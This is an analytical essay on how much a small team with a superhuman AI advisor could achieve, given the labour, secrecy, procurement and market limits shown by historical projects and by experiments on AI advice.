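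The number of finished units is therefore a poor guide to the amount of labour. Each bomb depended on a material that nobody could buy, and making even a little of it took huge plants. An advisor with a complete design in 1942 could have saved the scientists at Los Alamos much time, but the government would still have had to build and staff the plants. The government paid for several methods of making the material at once in case some failed, and with the advisor's help it might have chosen fewer. That could have been the most valuable advice, but even the cheapest of those methods needed thousands of people.

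Exceptional talent was not always useful in the plants. Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer who helped run the project, noticed that young women at Oak Ridge, many of them just out of high school, were getting more output from their machines than the physicists who had developed them. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist in charge of the method, agreed to a contest, and his scientists lost. Nichols thought the scientists wasted time investigating every small change in the dials, while the women adjusted the controls as they had been trained to. This is only one contest, described by the man who proposed it, but it suggests that the people best at designing a process may not be the best at running it all day.

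### Twenty missing clerks at Bletchley Park

The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park came closer than any aircraft maker to having an elite team with superhuman advice. They included Alan Turing and other outstanding mathematicians, and they could often read the enemy's plans. The organization had around 200 staff when it moved to the site in 1939.

By October 1941 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park were short of clerks. Turing and three colleagues, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, wrote directly to Prime Minister Winston Churchill because their requests through normal channels had failed. The section that sorted messages with punched-card machines had stopped working at night for lack of staff, which delayed the reading of German naval messages by at least 12 hours every day. About 20 untrained clerks would have been enough to restart the night shift. Another group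 needed about 20 trained typists to decode all the messages reaching it from the Middle East. Women from the naval service had been promised in July to test the output of the codebreaking machines, but they had still not come.

Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street himself. Churchill marked it "Action this day" and ordered that the codebreakers get everything they wanted. By early 1945 Bletchley Park and its outstations had about 9,000 staff, around three quarters of them women.

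The 12-hour delay caused by the shortage of clerks was serious because a decoded message about a submarine's position loses much of its value in half a day. The codebreakers could not have made up for this by being cleverer, and doing the filing themselves would have taken them away from work that only they could do. They needed Churchill because the people who controlled the supply of clerks didn't know what the clerks would be for, and secrecy made it hard to tell them.

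A present-day team could give much of this clerical work to software. An AI agent could sort and type messages, but an AI that only advises could do so only if its owner submitted each message as a separate question. Bletchley Park would have gained much more from an AI agent of ordinary ability than from a better strategist.

### Replicator

The Pentagon recently tried to use a small office to produce equipment in large numbers. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems, mostly drones and small uncrewed boats, within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Replicator had several of the advantages Johnson recommended. Hicks was the second most senior official in the department, and she gave a leading role to the Defense Innovation Unit, a small office that buys from commercial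 companies. Many of the systems already existed, so the companies mainly had to make more of them.

By the deadline the military had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. Some of the chosen systems were unfinished or unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in quantity. The Pentagon also had trouble with software to control drones from different makers together. Hicks had left office in January 2025, seven months before the deadline. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from losing the programme's patron, but the factories' limits did not depend on who held her job.

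Officials then moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under the military's Special Operations Command. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a separate plan, the Drone Dominance Program, to spend about $1 billion on simple attack drones over four rounds of orders. The first round was to buy 30,000 drones from 12 companies at $5,000 each, and the last round was to buy 150,000 from five companies at $2,300 each. The planned fall in price is plausible if the orders arrive, because on the F-117's learning curve the price would drop that far once total output had grown about ninefold.

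Replicator was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers, and a few hundred drones do little to offset that advantage. Its defenders can reasonably say that it got some drones into service much sooner than ordinary procurement would have, and that the Pentagon learned from it which companies could deliver.

Small teams can together produce very large numbers of units in some conditions, as they did in Ukraine. By its government's count, the country made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap. They came from hundreds of companies, some of which had started as a few volunteers in a workshop. The drones were simple enough for many workshops to copy, and there was wartime demand for every one that worked. A holder might use an advisor to design something equally easy to copy and then publish the plans. Publishing would give up control of the design, which would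 be a serious problem for anything the holder wanted to keep from competitors, though not for something like a water filter.

### Keeping a secret among 8,000 people

A holder who wants an advantage over competitors may also need to keep the plan quiet, and this gets harder as the workforce grows. The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a simple model of the problem in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the formula applies to any secret that one insider could give away. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

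L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

φ is the chance that at least one of the N people exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes then treats φ as the average number of exposures per year.

He estimated p from three real scandals: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The surveillance programme gave the lowest leak rate, about four in a million per person per year, and the FBI case the highest, about one in 4,000. Applying both rates to the U-2's project staff and to the Blackbird's peak workforce gives very different results over ten years.

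| People who know | Chance of exposure in ten years, lowest leak rate | Chance of exposure in ten years, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 8,000 | 28% | almost 100% |

Small teams clearly have an advantage here, but the figures are very rough. The formula assumes a group of constant size, and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) gives a more general version for one that grows or shrinks. The formula also caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63 percent, even for a secret that a million people know, because φ can never exceed 1.

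The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes more serious objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. He also counted everyone at each institution, including many who knew nothing, which makes each person look less likely to leak. For the surveillance programme he used all 30,000 staff of the agency. If only 300 had known enough to expose it, the leak rate per person would be 100 times higher. A team of 81 would then have a 28 percent chance of exposure over ten years, the same as 8,000 people at the original rate. Grimes admits that his head counts are probably too high, and says he chose them to give the conspirators the best case.

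The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Grimes describes leaks in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, as independent events with no memory, so one person's decision to talk has no effect on anyone else's. But a round of layoffs or a moral objection can make many people want to talk at once, and a shared loyalty can keep thousands quiet. Suppose half of all projects never leak and the other half leak at twice Grimes's highest rate. The average person is as likely to talk as before, but an 8,000-person project has about a 50 percent chance of exposure in ten years, instead of almost 100 percent.

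Bletchley Park's staff were apparently loyal. Its thousands of former staff said almost nothing in public for nearly 30 years, until a retired officer's book made the story widely known in 1974. Such a long silence would have been practically impossible at Grimes's highest leak rate. The Manhattan Project also stayed out of public view until the first bomb fell, partly because its rules kept most workers from knowing what they were making. But both had Soviet spies, and a leak to a competitor may be worse for the holder than a leak to a newspaper.

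OXCART's workers also kept quiet. McIninch reports that hardly any accounts of the programme had leaked, despite the number of people involved. But other people could see the aircraft. Airline crews spotted it in flight, partly because it needed at least 86 miles to turn at full speed. The Pentagon also found its spending increasingly hard to explain. By early 1964 the editor of *Aviation Week* knew that something very secret was going on at the Skunk Works and had indicated that he would not let another publication get the story first. In February President Johnson announced the Air Force's version of the aircraft, which served as cover for the CIA's. Grimes's model deliberately leaves out discovery by outsiders. For a large physical project, such discovery may matter more than leaks, since outsiders can see the buildings and deliveries that 8,000 people need even if none of them talks.

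The F-117 stayed officially secret for ten years, until November 1988, although journalists wrote about a stealth fighter well before then and a toy company sold a model of one, with the wrong shape, in 1986. The secrecy slowed and complicated the work. Each worker needed a clearance that took several months, and people waiting for theirs worked in a separate shop on parts that revealed nothing secret. Rich told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the clearance process held the project back. Pilots could fly only at night, and for eight years chartered airliners carried staff to a remote base each week. A team of 50 people who already trust each other would avoid nearly all of these burdens.

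Hagen points out that many plans also need secrecy only for a while. Even at Grimes's highest rate, a team of 81 would have had about a 1 percent chance of exposure over the eight months it took to get the U-2 into the air. At the same rate, 8,000 people working for two years would have had an 82 percent chance.

### Plans that need only a few units

Supporters of small teams can reply that these cases are a biased sample, because a good advisor would avoid plans that need so many people. Their best example is the U-2, which in a few flights gave Eisenhower information about the Soviet Union that no number of ordinary aircraft could have collected.

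The A-12's record once it was flying supports them too. In May 1967 the CIA sent three of the planes to the Japanese island of Okinawa, with more than 250 support staff, because President Johnson feared that North Vietnam was hiding missiles that could hit the South. On the first mission the pilot crossed North Vietnam in less than nine minutes and photographed 70 of its 190 known anti-aircraft missile sites. Within two months, analysts had enough pictures to conclude that the missiles Johnson feared were not there. In January 1968, after North Korea seized an American ship, the *Pueblo*, a single A-12 flight found it.

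Small teams are unusually well suited to producing information, since a photograph, a mathematical proof or the formula for a drug is as useful to a whole government as to one person. Treating many patients or guarding a long border still takes many people, because each patient and each mile of border needs somebody's attention.

Even so, a plan that needs few units may still need many people to make them.

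| Project | Early or central group | People at the peak | What they produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | 81 project staff | about 600 at two plants | first 50 aircraft |
| Blackbird family | 75 designers | nearly 8,000 | 49 aircraft |
| F-117 | about 75 | a few thousand | 59 aircraft |
| Manhattan Project | 100 planned at Los Alamos | about 129,000 | 3 bombs by August 1945 |

Johnson could adapt the U-2 from an existing fighter, but almost every part of the A-12 was new. By the time it was ready, it was no longer needed to photograph the Soviet Union, because President Kennedy had ruled out further flights over the country and satellites could do the job instead. In December 1966 senior officials decided to end the programme, five months before the aircraft's first mission. It flew 29 missions in all.

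A holder choosing between plans should therefore ask the advisor how many person-years and how many units each one needs. Fifty people working for five years can supply 250 person-years, a little over a third of the work that went into one Blackbird.

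## What contractors and open markets can and cannot supply

When 8,000 people were building Blackbirds in the mid-1960s, the CIA bought their work from Lockheed instead of employing them itself. Lockheed in turn bought from hundreds of other firms. A holder with 50 people and enough money could likewise try to buy the labor the team lacks from other companies.

Buying is attractive because a seller already has trained staff, a working plant and routines for handling orders, all of which a new team might need years to build. The seller doesn't have to agree with the buyer's plan or even know what it is, which is why Yudkowsky thought an AI with no body could get so much done through paid strangers. The buyer also avoids becoming a large organisation, since it can order welded tanks and manage that order instead of hiring and managing 2,000 welders.

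In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms employ people at all if markets work this well. He answered that buying also has costs, since someone has to find a seller, describe the job, agree a price and check the result. Firms hire when those costs are higher than the cost of directing employees. A superhuman advisor would lower several of these buying costs, because it could write the specification, suggest suppliers in any country and notice when a bid makes no sense. On Coase's reasoning, its holder could therefore buy in more work than an ordinary firm of the same size. But the advisor can't shorten a supplier's queue, and a plan with many suppliers has to wait for the slowest. If ten parts each have a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, and their delays are independent, there is only a 35 percent chance that all ten will.

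### Titanium from the Soviet Union

Titanium alloy made up more than 90 percent of the A-12's airframe. Robarge writes that the base metal was so scarce that some had to come covertly from the Soviet Union, which had the largest known reserves and was the country the aircraft was meant to photograph. The story is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. MiGFlug's *Soviet Titanium Built America's Greatest Spy Plane* points out that it rests mainly on the memoir of Ben Rich, who says the Soviets had no idea what they were contributing to. Robarge's history cites the same memoir, so it does not confirm the story independently.

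If Rich is right, this was close to an ideal purchase. Titanium had many uses, so an order for it revealed little about the buyer's purpose, and the seller had no reason to ask about aircraft.

Turning the metal into an aeroplane was much harder. Lockheed's supplier had trouble making the finished alloy well enough, and at first Lockheed rejected 95 percent of what arrived. At that rate, a buyer needs 20 tons delivered to get one usable ton. A buyer who could not test the alloy would have done worse, because they would have built aircraft from defective metal.

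Even good alloy caused problems that no seller could have warned Lockheed about. Wing panels spot-welded in summer failed within six or seven weeks, while those welded in winter lasted indefinitely. The cause was the water Lockheed used to wash the panels, which the city of Burbank chlorinated heavily in summer to control algae. Switching to distilled water solved the problem. Bolt heads also fell off in the heat because cadmium-plated wrenches had left traces of cadmium on them, so staff searched hundreds of tool boxes to remove the wrenches. An advisor that knew enough chemistry might have predicted both faults if somebody had thought to tell it about the water and the wrenches.

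The A-12's project managers paid Eastman Kodak to develop a second camera design in case Perkin-Elmer, the main manufacturer, ran into trouble. They turned out not to need the backup, since Perkin-Elmer's camera flew on every mission and failed only once. The engines had no second supplier, and Pratt & Whitney's delays held up the whole programme.

### How a large order moves the price

Someone who buys a few tons of metal can usually treat the price as fixed, but someone who wants a tenth of the world's supply will have to pay a higher price to get producers to make more or other buyers to use less.

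Let S be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. Let D be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which other buyers cut back. A newcomer wants an amount equal to a share q of the market's normal sales. If the price rises by a fraction x, sellers provide roughly xS more and other buyers take roughly xD less. These two amounts must add up to q, so

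x = q / (S + D)

In the short run, the elasticities of supply and demand are often both low for raw materials and specialised equipment, because a new mine or factory takes years to build and existing customers can't easily redesign their products. If the two add up to 0.3, an order for 1 percent of the market raises the price by about 3 percent, and an order for 10 percent raises it by about 33 percent.

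| Order as a share of the market | S + D = 0.3 | S + D = 1 | S + D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 83% | 25% | 8% |

The last part of a large order costs more than the table shows because it also raises the price of the rest of the order. If the elasticities add up to 0.3, a buyer who goes from 9 to 10 percent of the market pays about 63 percent above the original price for that last 1 percent of the market.

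Moving to the right in the table mostly takes time, because over five years producers build plants and other customers find substitutes. An advisor could speed this up for its holder by finding a cheaper material that does the same job, or by splitting a large purchase into small ones across several markets. A holder who needs a particular thing this year stays in the left-hand column.

The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes and tends to understate the price increase from very large orders. It also assumes that nobody else buys because the price is rising, an assumption that failed badly in the silver market in 1979.

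### The Hunt brothers' silver

In the early 1970s, Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil magnate, decided that silver was underpriced at about $2 an ounce. According to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report from the SEC, the American securities regulator, they and a company linked to them controlled about 123 million ounces at the end of July 1979 and 195 million by the end of the year. That was about 15 percent of estimated world stocks, and more than American industry used in a year.

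Over the same five months the price rose from about $9 an ounce to more than $34, and in January 1980 it passed $50. The Hunts' purchases do not explain all of this. The 72 million ounces they added were about 5.5 percent of world stocks, which would raise the price by about 18 percent under the formula with elasticities of 0.3. The comparison is crude, because only part of the world's stock was for sale at any time, but other people were certainly buying as well. A large buyer can set off a rush and then has to pay the higher prices it causes.

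About half of the Hunts' holding was in futures, which are contracts to buy silver at an agreed price on a later date. A deposit of $30,000 controlled silver worth more than $170,000. While the price rose, their brokers paid them the gains in cash every day. At the end of 1979, each $1 rise in the price of an ounce brought them about $97 million.

The high price also hurt the Hunts, because industrial users quickly cut back and people who already owned silver sold it. The exchanges where the brothers traded raised the deposits they required and limited how much any one trader could hold, in some cases retroactively. On 21 January the Commodity Exchange in New York (Comex) restricted silver futures trading to closing out existing contracts. The next day the price fell by about $10. The brothers could keep what they had, but new buyers could no longer support the price.

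The Hunts now had to pay cash each time the price fell, and they borrowed heavily to do it. Barclays Bank refused them a $100 million loan in March, partly because it would be secured by so much silver that selling it might push the price too low to cover the debt. A large holding therefore can't be valued at the market price, because selling it would lower the price. By 27 March, when silver closed at $10.80, the Hunts had stopped paying their brokers and had about $1.75 billion in silver-related debts. For several days officials feared that their default would bring down some of the largest firms on Wall Street.

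The Hunt brothers and others accused the exchanges' governors of changing the rules out of self-interest, since some governors or their employers stood to gain if silver fell. In 1982 the federal commodities regulator reported that it had found no evidence that would prove a conflict of interest. In 1985 it filed a complaint against the Hunts. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* reported the charge that they had manipulated the market, in a scheme that cost them more than $1 billion.

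The exchanges had a decent argument for stepping in, because the brokers guaranteed the Hunts' contracts and stood to lose heavily if the family could not pay. By 27 March one broker, Bache, could have lost more than the capital it held above the required minimum. But the officials' motives hardly matter to a buyer, because a market's owners can change its rules when one customer becomes too big, whether they are public-spirited or selfish. An advisor would probably have predicted the intervention, and its best advice might have been to stop at a much smaller holding.

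### Libya and the Khan network

In the second half of the 1990s, Libya set out to buy a nuclear weapons programme from a black-market network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work. Libya ordered equipment for a large enrichment plant, along with material, training and documents. Estimates of what it paid start at about $100 million.

Khan's network was a small group that contracted out most of its work. Its middlemen placed orders with workshops and trading companies in several countries, and many of these suppliers made only one kind of part. A Malaysian firm that made thousands of components said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

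Libya never had a working plant. International inspectors found a great deal of unassembled equipment. Suppliers had not delivered important parts, and Libyan staff had run only a few machines in tests. The country had too few engineers to assemble such a plant or to tell which parts were bad, and a customer in an illegal market can't sue a supplier who fails to deliver. Pakistan had also bought many parts abroad, but it had a state laboratory with thousands of staff to use them.

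The purchases also exposed the plan. American and British intelligence services had got inside the network years earlier, through some of the people who worked for it. In October 2003 they had a ship diverted to Italy, where officials found parts from Malaysia bound for Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with both countries, and that December it announced it was giving up the programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television early in 2004. A long list of suppliers makes a secret harder to keep, much as a large workforce does, because each firm has employees, invoices and shipping papers that the buyer doesn't control.

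### Operation Warp Speed

The best case for buying on a large scale is Operation Warp Speed, a programme the United States government announced in May 2020 to obtain COVID-19 vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccine research at GSK, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna ran its logistics. An organisation chart from that year showed about 90 leaders. They had roughly $18 billion to spend by the autumn, and companies did most of the work.

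The leadership backed six vaccines of three different types so that the programme could survive one failure. It also paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna received about $2.5 billion for development and its first 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own research, and the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the regulator authorised the vaccine. Companies normally wait for trial results before building up production. Because the government carried the risk, factories could start while the trials were still running.

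The regulator authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A small group of buyers had helped get a new medicine to the public in a fraction of the usual time. But production lagged behind the plans. Fewer than 3 million people had received a first dose by the end of the year, although officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million. By the end of January the companies had released about 64 million doses instead of the 300 million originally planned.

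Money alone was not enough to get the supplies. Vaccine factories all needed the same filters, plastic bags and glass vials at the same time, and the few firms that made them already had other customers. The government used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it order a supplier to fill some contracts before others, to prioritize 18 supply contracts for vaccine makers. It also sped up visas for foreign technicians and lent military personnel to two plants short of quality-control staff.

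Giving one buyer priority delays others. A factory that made Tepezza, a drug for a thyroid condition that can damage the eyes, had to give its production slots to COVID vaccines, and patients went without the drug for months. In 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, complained that American rules were holding up materials he needed. American officials replied that they had not banned any exports. Both were probably right, since a supplier with a full order book can obey a priority rule by making foreign customers wait.

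Reserving a factory did not ensure that it worked well. The government had paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore available for emergencies. In early 2021, workers there ruined a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, enough for about 15 million doses, by contaminating it with ingredients from another company's vaccine.

A private holder could copy the advance payments and the practice of backing several suppliers at once. An advisor could improve on both by picking better candidates. But no private buyer can use the Defense Production Act, and in a shortage a private buyer is more likely to have to wait.

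### How xAI built a data centre in Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the best recent example of a private buyer moving faster than its industry usually does. In 2024 it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Musk said the project took 122 days from start to finish. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said a project of that size would normally take about four years, but he had a reason to praise xAI because Nvidia had sold it the chips.

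Much of the speed came from buying things that already existed. xAI took over an empty former Electrolux appliance factory rather than constructing a building, and Dell and Supermicro assembled the servers. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $3 billion. Musk also had Nvidia send thousands of chips from Tesla's large order to X and xAI first, saying that Tesla had nowhere to plug them in. That saved months of waiting, but only someone who controls a second large customer can do it.

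Electricity was the hardest part. The site needed about 150 megawatts, and the regional utility did not approve that much until November 2024, two months after Musk announced that the data centre was running. xAI filled the gap with gas turbines small enough to deliver by trailer, and used large Tesla batteries to smooth sudden changes in demand. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines at the site in the spring of 2025.

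xAI ran the turbines without air pollution permits, relying on a local exemption for equipment that stays in one place for less than a year. The county's health department agreed that the exemption applied. Residents of the mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby, which already had much industrial pollution, objected strongly, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after xAI began running turbines. Had xAI waited for the permit, it would have lost most of the time it saved by building in 122 days.

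xAI used the same method for a second data centre, this time with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that large turbines need permits even when their owners call them temporary. Mississippi approved 41 turbines for the site that March, over local opposition. So the company got its electricity both times. The next firm to try this will find the exemption narrower, and opponents who know what to look for.

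Others who want to copy xAI also face longer queues. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. One of them, GE Vernova, said in December 2025 that it had sold out through 2028 and had little left for 2029, so a new customer in late 2026 would probably wait about three years. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks. If that has not changed, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive in mid-2029.

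Advanced chips come sooner, but their makers often ration them. SK Hynix, the leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, said in late 2025 that it had already sold everything it would make in 2026. The price formula is a little misleading here, because a manufacturer in this position may charge less than the full market price to keep its regular customers, and make them queue instead. Money then helps less than a long relationship does. By Nvidia's count, the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million H100-generation chips in 2024, and a supplier will be reluctant to disappoint any of them for a newcomer.

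### A company with two employees

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2024 that AI would make it possible for one person to build a company worth $1 billion. In April 2026 the New York Times profiled Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online, as a near example. It had two full-time employees, Matthew Gallagher and his brother, and expected $1.8 billion in sales for the year. According to Moneywise, Altman told the newspaper he had won a bet with friends about when such a company would appear.

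Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, explains how two people could run Medvi. Gallagher used several AI systems to build the business, and two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provided the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Contract engineers and agencies did other work. The brothers supplied the brand and the advertising. The company had almost no employees but depended on many people outside it. The sales figures are for revenue, so they don't show how much was left after paying everyone else.

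On 20 February, before the profile appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter. The agency objected to claims on a Medvi-branded website that made the company look like the maker of its drugs and implied that the FDA had approved the drugs. Medvi answered that the site belonged to a marketing partner and that it had never received a letter. Buntz notes that the letter is addressed to Medvi and includes a Medvi email address.

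Buntz found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements in Facebook and Instagram's shared database, many of them under the names of doctors who do not seem to exist. Gallagher said that perhaps 30 percent of the company's advertising came through outside marketers, and that Medvi tried to remove such advertisements when it found them. At one minute each, checking 5,000 advertisements would take one person 83 hours, or about two weeks of work, and new ones appear every day. An AI agent could do that work, but an AI advisor would need one of the brothers to show it each advertisement.

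Medvi was also exposed to its suppliers' problems. In January 2026 a hacker broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. A lawsuit against OpenLoop and a pharmacy alleges that tablets sold through Medvi and other sites could not work, because digestion destroys the drug before it reaches the blood. The complaint does not name Medvi as a defendant, but describes it as one of at least a dozen nearly identical online shops that sold the same product through OpenLoop. If that is accurate, competitors could buy the same product and services, and Medvi differed from them only in name.

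The business also depended on a legal exception that lets American pharmacies make their own versions of approved drugs in some circumstances, including during shortages. In December 2024 and February 2025, the FDA declared the shortages of the two main weight-loss drugs over. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result was no longer a copy. On 1 April 2026, the day before the Times profile, the FDA said that such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber records why a particular patient needs it.

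Regulators could act against many small companies at once. According to Close Concerns, a diabetes and obesity research firm, the FDA announced that it would limit access to the active ingredients for copied drugs. Hims & Hers, a much larger online seller, dropped its plan for a $49 pill after pressure from the agency and legal action by the drug's manufacturer. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reported another 25 warning letters to online sellers in June. A firm that contracts out nearly everything can grow very quickly, but it has no plant or research of its own to fall back on if a regulator cuts off an ingredient.

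Gallagher defends the model by saying that it lowers prices and lets people get treatment from home. He may be right, and contracting out is not improper in itself. Many honest companies buy in their manufacturing and delivery. Medvi's experience is more a warning about supervision, because two people remained responsible for work they could not watch.

### What stays for sale as orders grow

Some things, such as ordinary cloud computing, remain easy to buy even in very large amounts. Several large companies sell it and together take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A team that spent $1 billion a year on it would account for well under 1 percent of the market and, by the earlier formula, would hardly affect the price. Standard electronic parts, freight, laboratory tests and routine legal or accounting work are also easy to buy, because many firms offer them, buyers can switch suppliers,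 and most orders need nobody's permission.

A second group of inputs can be bought, but only slowly. Large turbines, transformers, advanced chips and specialised factory space come from a few suppliers, who take years to expand. A small first order may be filled quickly, particularly if the buyer finds equipment or space that somebody else no longer needs, as xAI did with its factory. Later orders have to wait. An advisor is probably most useful here before a shortage starts, when it can tell its holder to reserve a place in the queue early or choose a design that avoids the scarce part.

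A company can't simply buy permits, legal priority or exemptions, because the people who grant them are not supposed to sell them. It can hire good lawyers and promise jobs, but it can't count on getting a pollution permit by a set date. Heavy use of an exemption also tends to bring it to an end.

Open markets have another drawback for a holder who wants to stay ahead of competitors: the competitors can use them too. OpenLoop could serve a dozen shops as easily as one. If everything in a plan is for sale, the holder's advantage lasts only until somebody else works out what to buy, and the holder's large purchases help them do so.

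Finally, the buyer needs people who can tell whether a delivery is good. Lockheed could reject 95 percent of its alloy because its staff could recognize good alloy, while Libya had no comparable staff for what it bought. Fifty well-chosen people can do a lot of this checking, and an advisor could tell them which tests to run and what the results mean. A small team might then control far more work than it could do itself, at least until deliveries arrive faster than its members can inspect them.

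## How much AI advice adds to what a small team can do

An advisor could tell a small team how to test a delivery of titanium, but somebody would still have to cut the sample and break it. Studies of AI at work often don't separate advice from work the AI does itself. Researchers usually count a programmer as using AI whether a chatbot explains how to fix a bug or an AI agent fixes it, but a superhuman advisor would only explain the fix. Several of the largest measured effects come from agents, so they are a poor guide to what advice can do.

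### Business advice in Kenya

The clearest test of advice alone took place in 2023. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues randomly gave half of a group of Kenyan business owners an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other half an online training guide. Owners sent the assistant questions over WhatsApp and received suggestions. It could not serve a customer or place an order, so it could affect a business only through what the owner decided to do. According to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 640 owners took part between May and November, and four in five had never used such a tool.

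On average, the advice had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses performed in the bottom half before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those in the top half may have done over 15 percent better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, which mixed generic tips with ideas suited to their business. The weaker performers more often followed the generic tips, such as cutting prices or buying advertising. Among the stronger performers, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

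This is some of the best experimental support for hand-picking, since similar advice seems to have helped some people and harmed others. But judgment may not explain the whole difference, since an owner short of cash can cut a price tomorrow but may not be able to buy new stock. Otis and colleagues are also more certain of the gap between the two groups than of the gain for the top group.

GPT-4 was a weak adviser by the standards of late 2026. A superhuman advisor should leave out harmful tips, so the trial probably understates what such an advisor could add and overstates how much judgment its users would need. Newer trials may help settle this. Cirera and colleagues (2026) plan a final survey in 2027 for *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*. In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, Anderson and colleagues (2026) are studying an AI mentor for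 entrepreneurs in Kampala.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether AI can replace a human teammate. At one-day workshops between May and July 2024, they randomly assigned staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Participants developed proposals for real problems in their own business units, and experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI. The analysis covers 791 people and 550 proposals.

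| Who wrote the proposal | Gain in average quality, in standard deviations | Share rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average proposal to about the 64th percentile of proposals by people working alone without AI. Adding a colleague to someone with AI barely raised average quality, but pairs with AI wrote more of the very best proposals. In the right-hand column, only the figure for pairs with AI differs clearly from the 5.8 percent for people working alone without it.

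That advantage mostly disappears if the holder compares results per person instead of per proposal. Four people with AI would have about a 28 percent chance of producing at least one top proposal if they worked in two pairs, and about a 27 percent chance if they worked separately. These figures treat the proposals as independent, and somebody would have to recognise the good one. Participants wrote five ideas each before choosing one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time and pairs with AI about 37 percent of the time, so AI seems to have improved the ideas more than the choice among them.

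The experiment doesn't separate the AI's advice from its labour. Many participants took more than three quarters of the sentences in their final text from the AI, while others used it only to discuss ideas. People with AI also submitted about 890 words on average, compared with 380 for those working alone without it, and the extra length may have impressed the evaluators. Both facts suggest the results overstate the effect of advice by itself. The participants also didn't have to make or sell anything, and a better proposal may improve a finished product much less. But GPT-4 is weaker than a superhuman advisor, which biases the results the other way.

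### Whether good advice makes hand-picking unnecessary

At Procter & Gamble, AI helped staff who rarely developed products. Their scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when they worked alone with AI, but by only 0.02 when they worked in pairs without it. This fits poorly with the Kenyan result, where the weaker performers did worse with AI.

The model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) helps explain the difference. People in the model face problems of varying difficulty and solve the ones they know how to solve. They can ask someone more knowledgeable for help, but helping takes time, so firms give routine problems to less knowledgeable workers and save experts for the problems those workers can't solve. An autonomous AI can take on problems itself as well as answer workers' questions, while an AI that isn't autonomous can only answer questions.

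Suppose the difficulty of problems is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person has time for 20 problems. A novice with knowledge of 0.5 solves 10 of them, and an expert with 0.9 solves 18. An AI with knowledge of 0.8 that can only assist raises the novice to 16 but doesn't help the expert. If the AI can work alone, it can take 100 problems, solve 80 and pass the hardest 20 to the expert. The expert solves half of those, which brings their total to 90.

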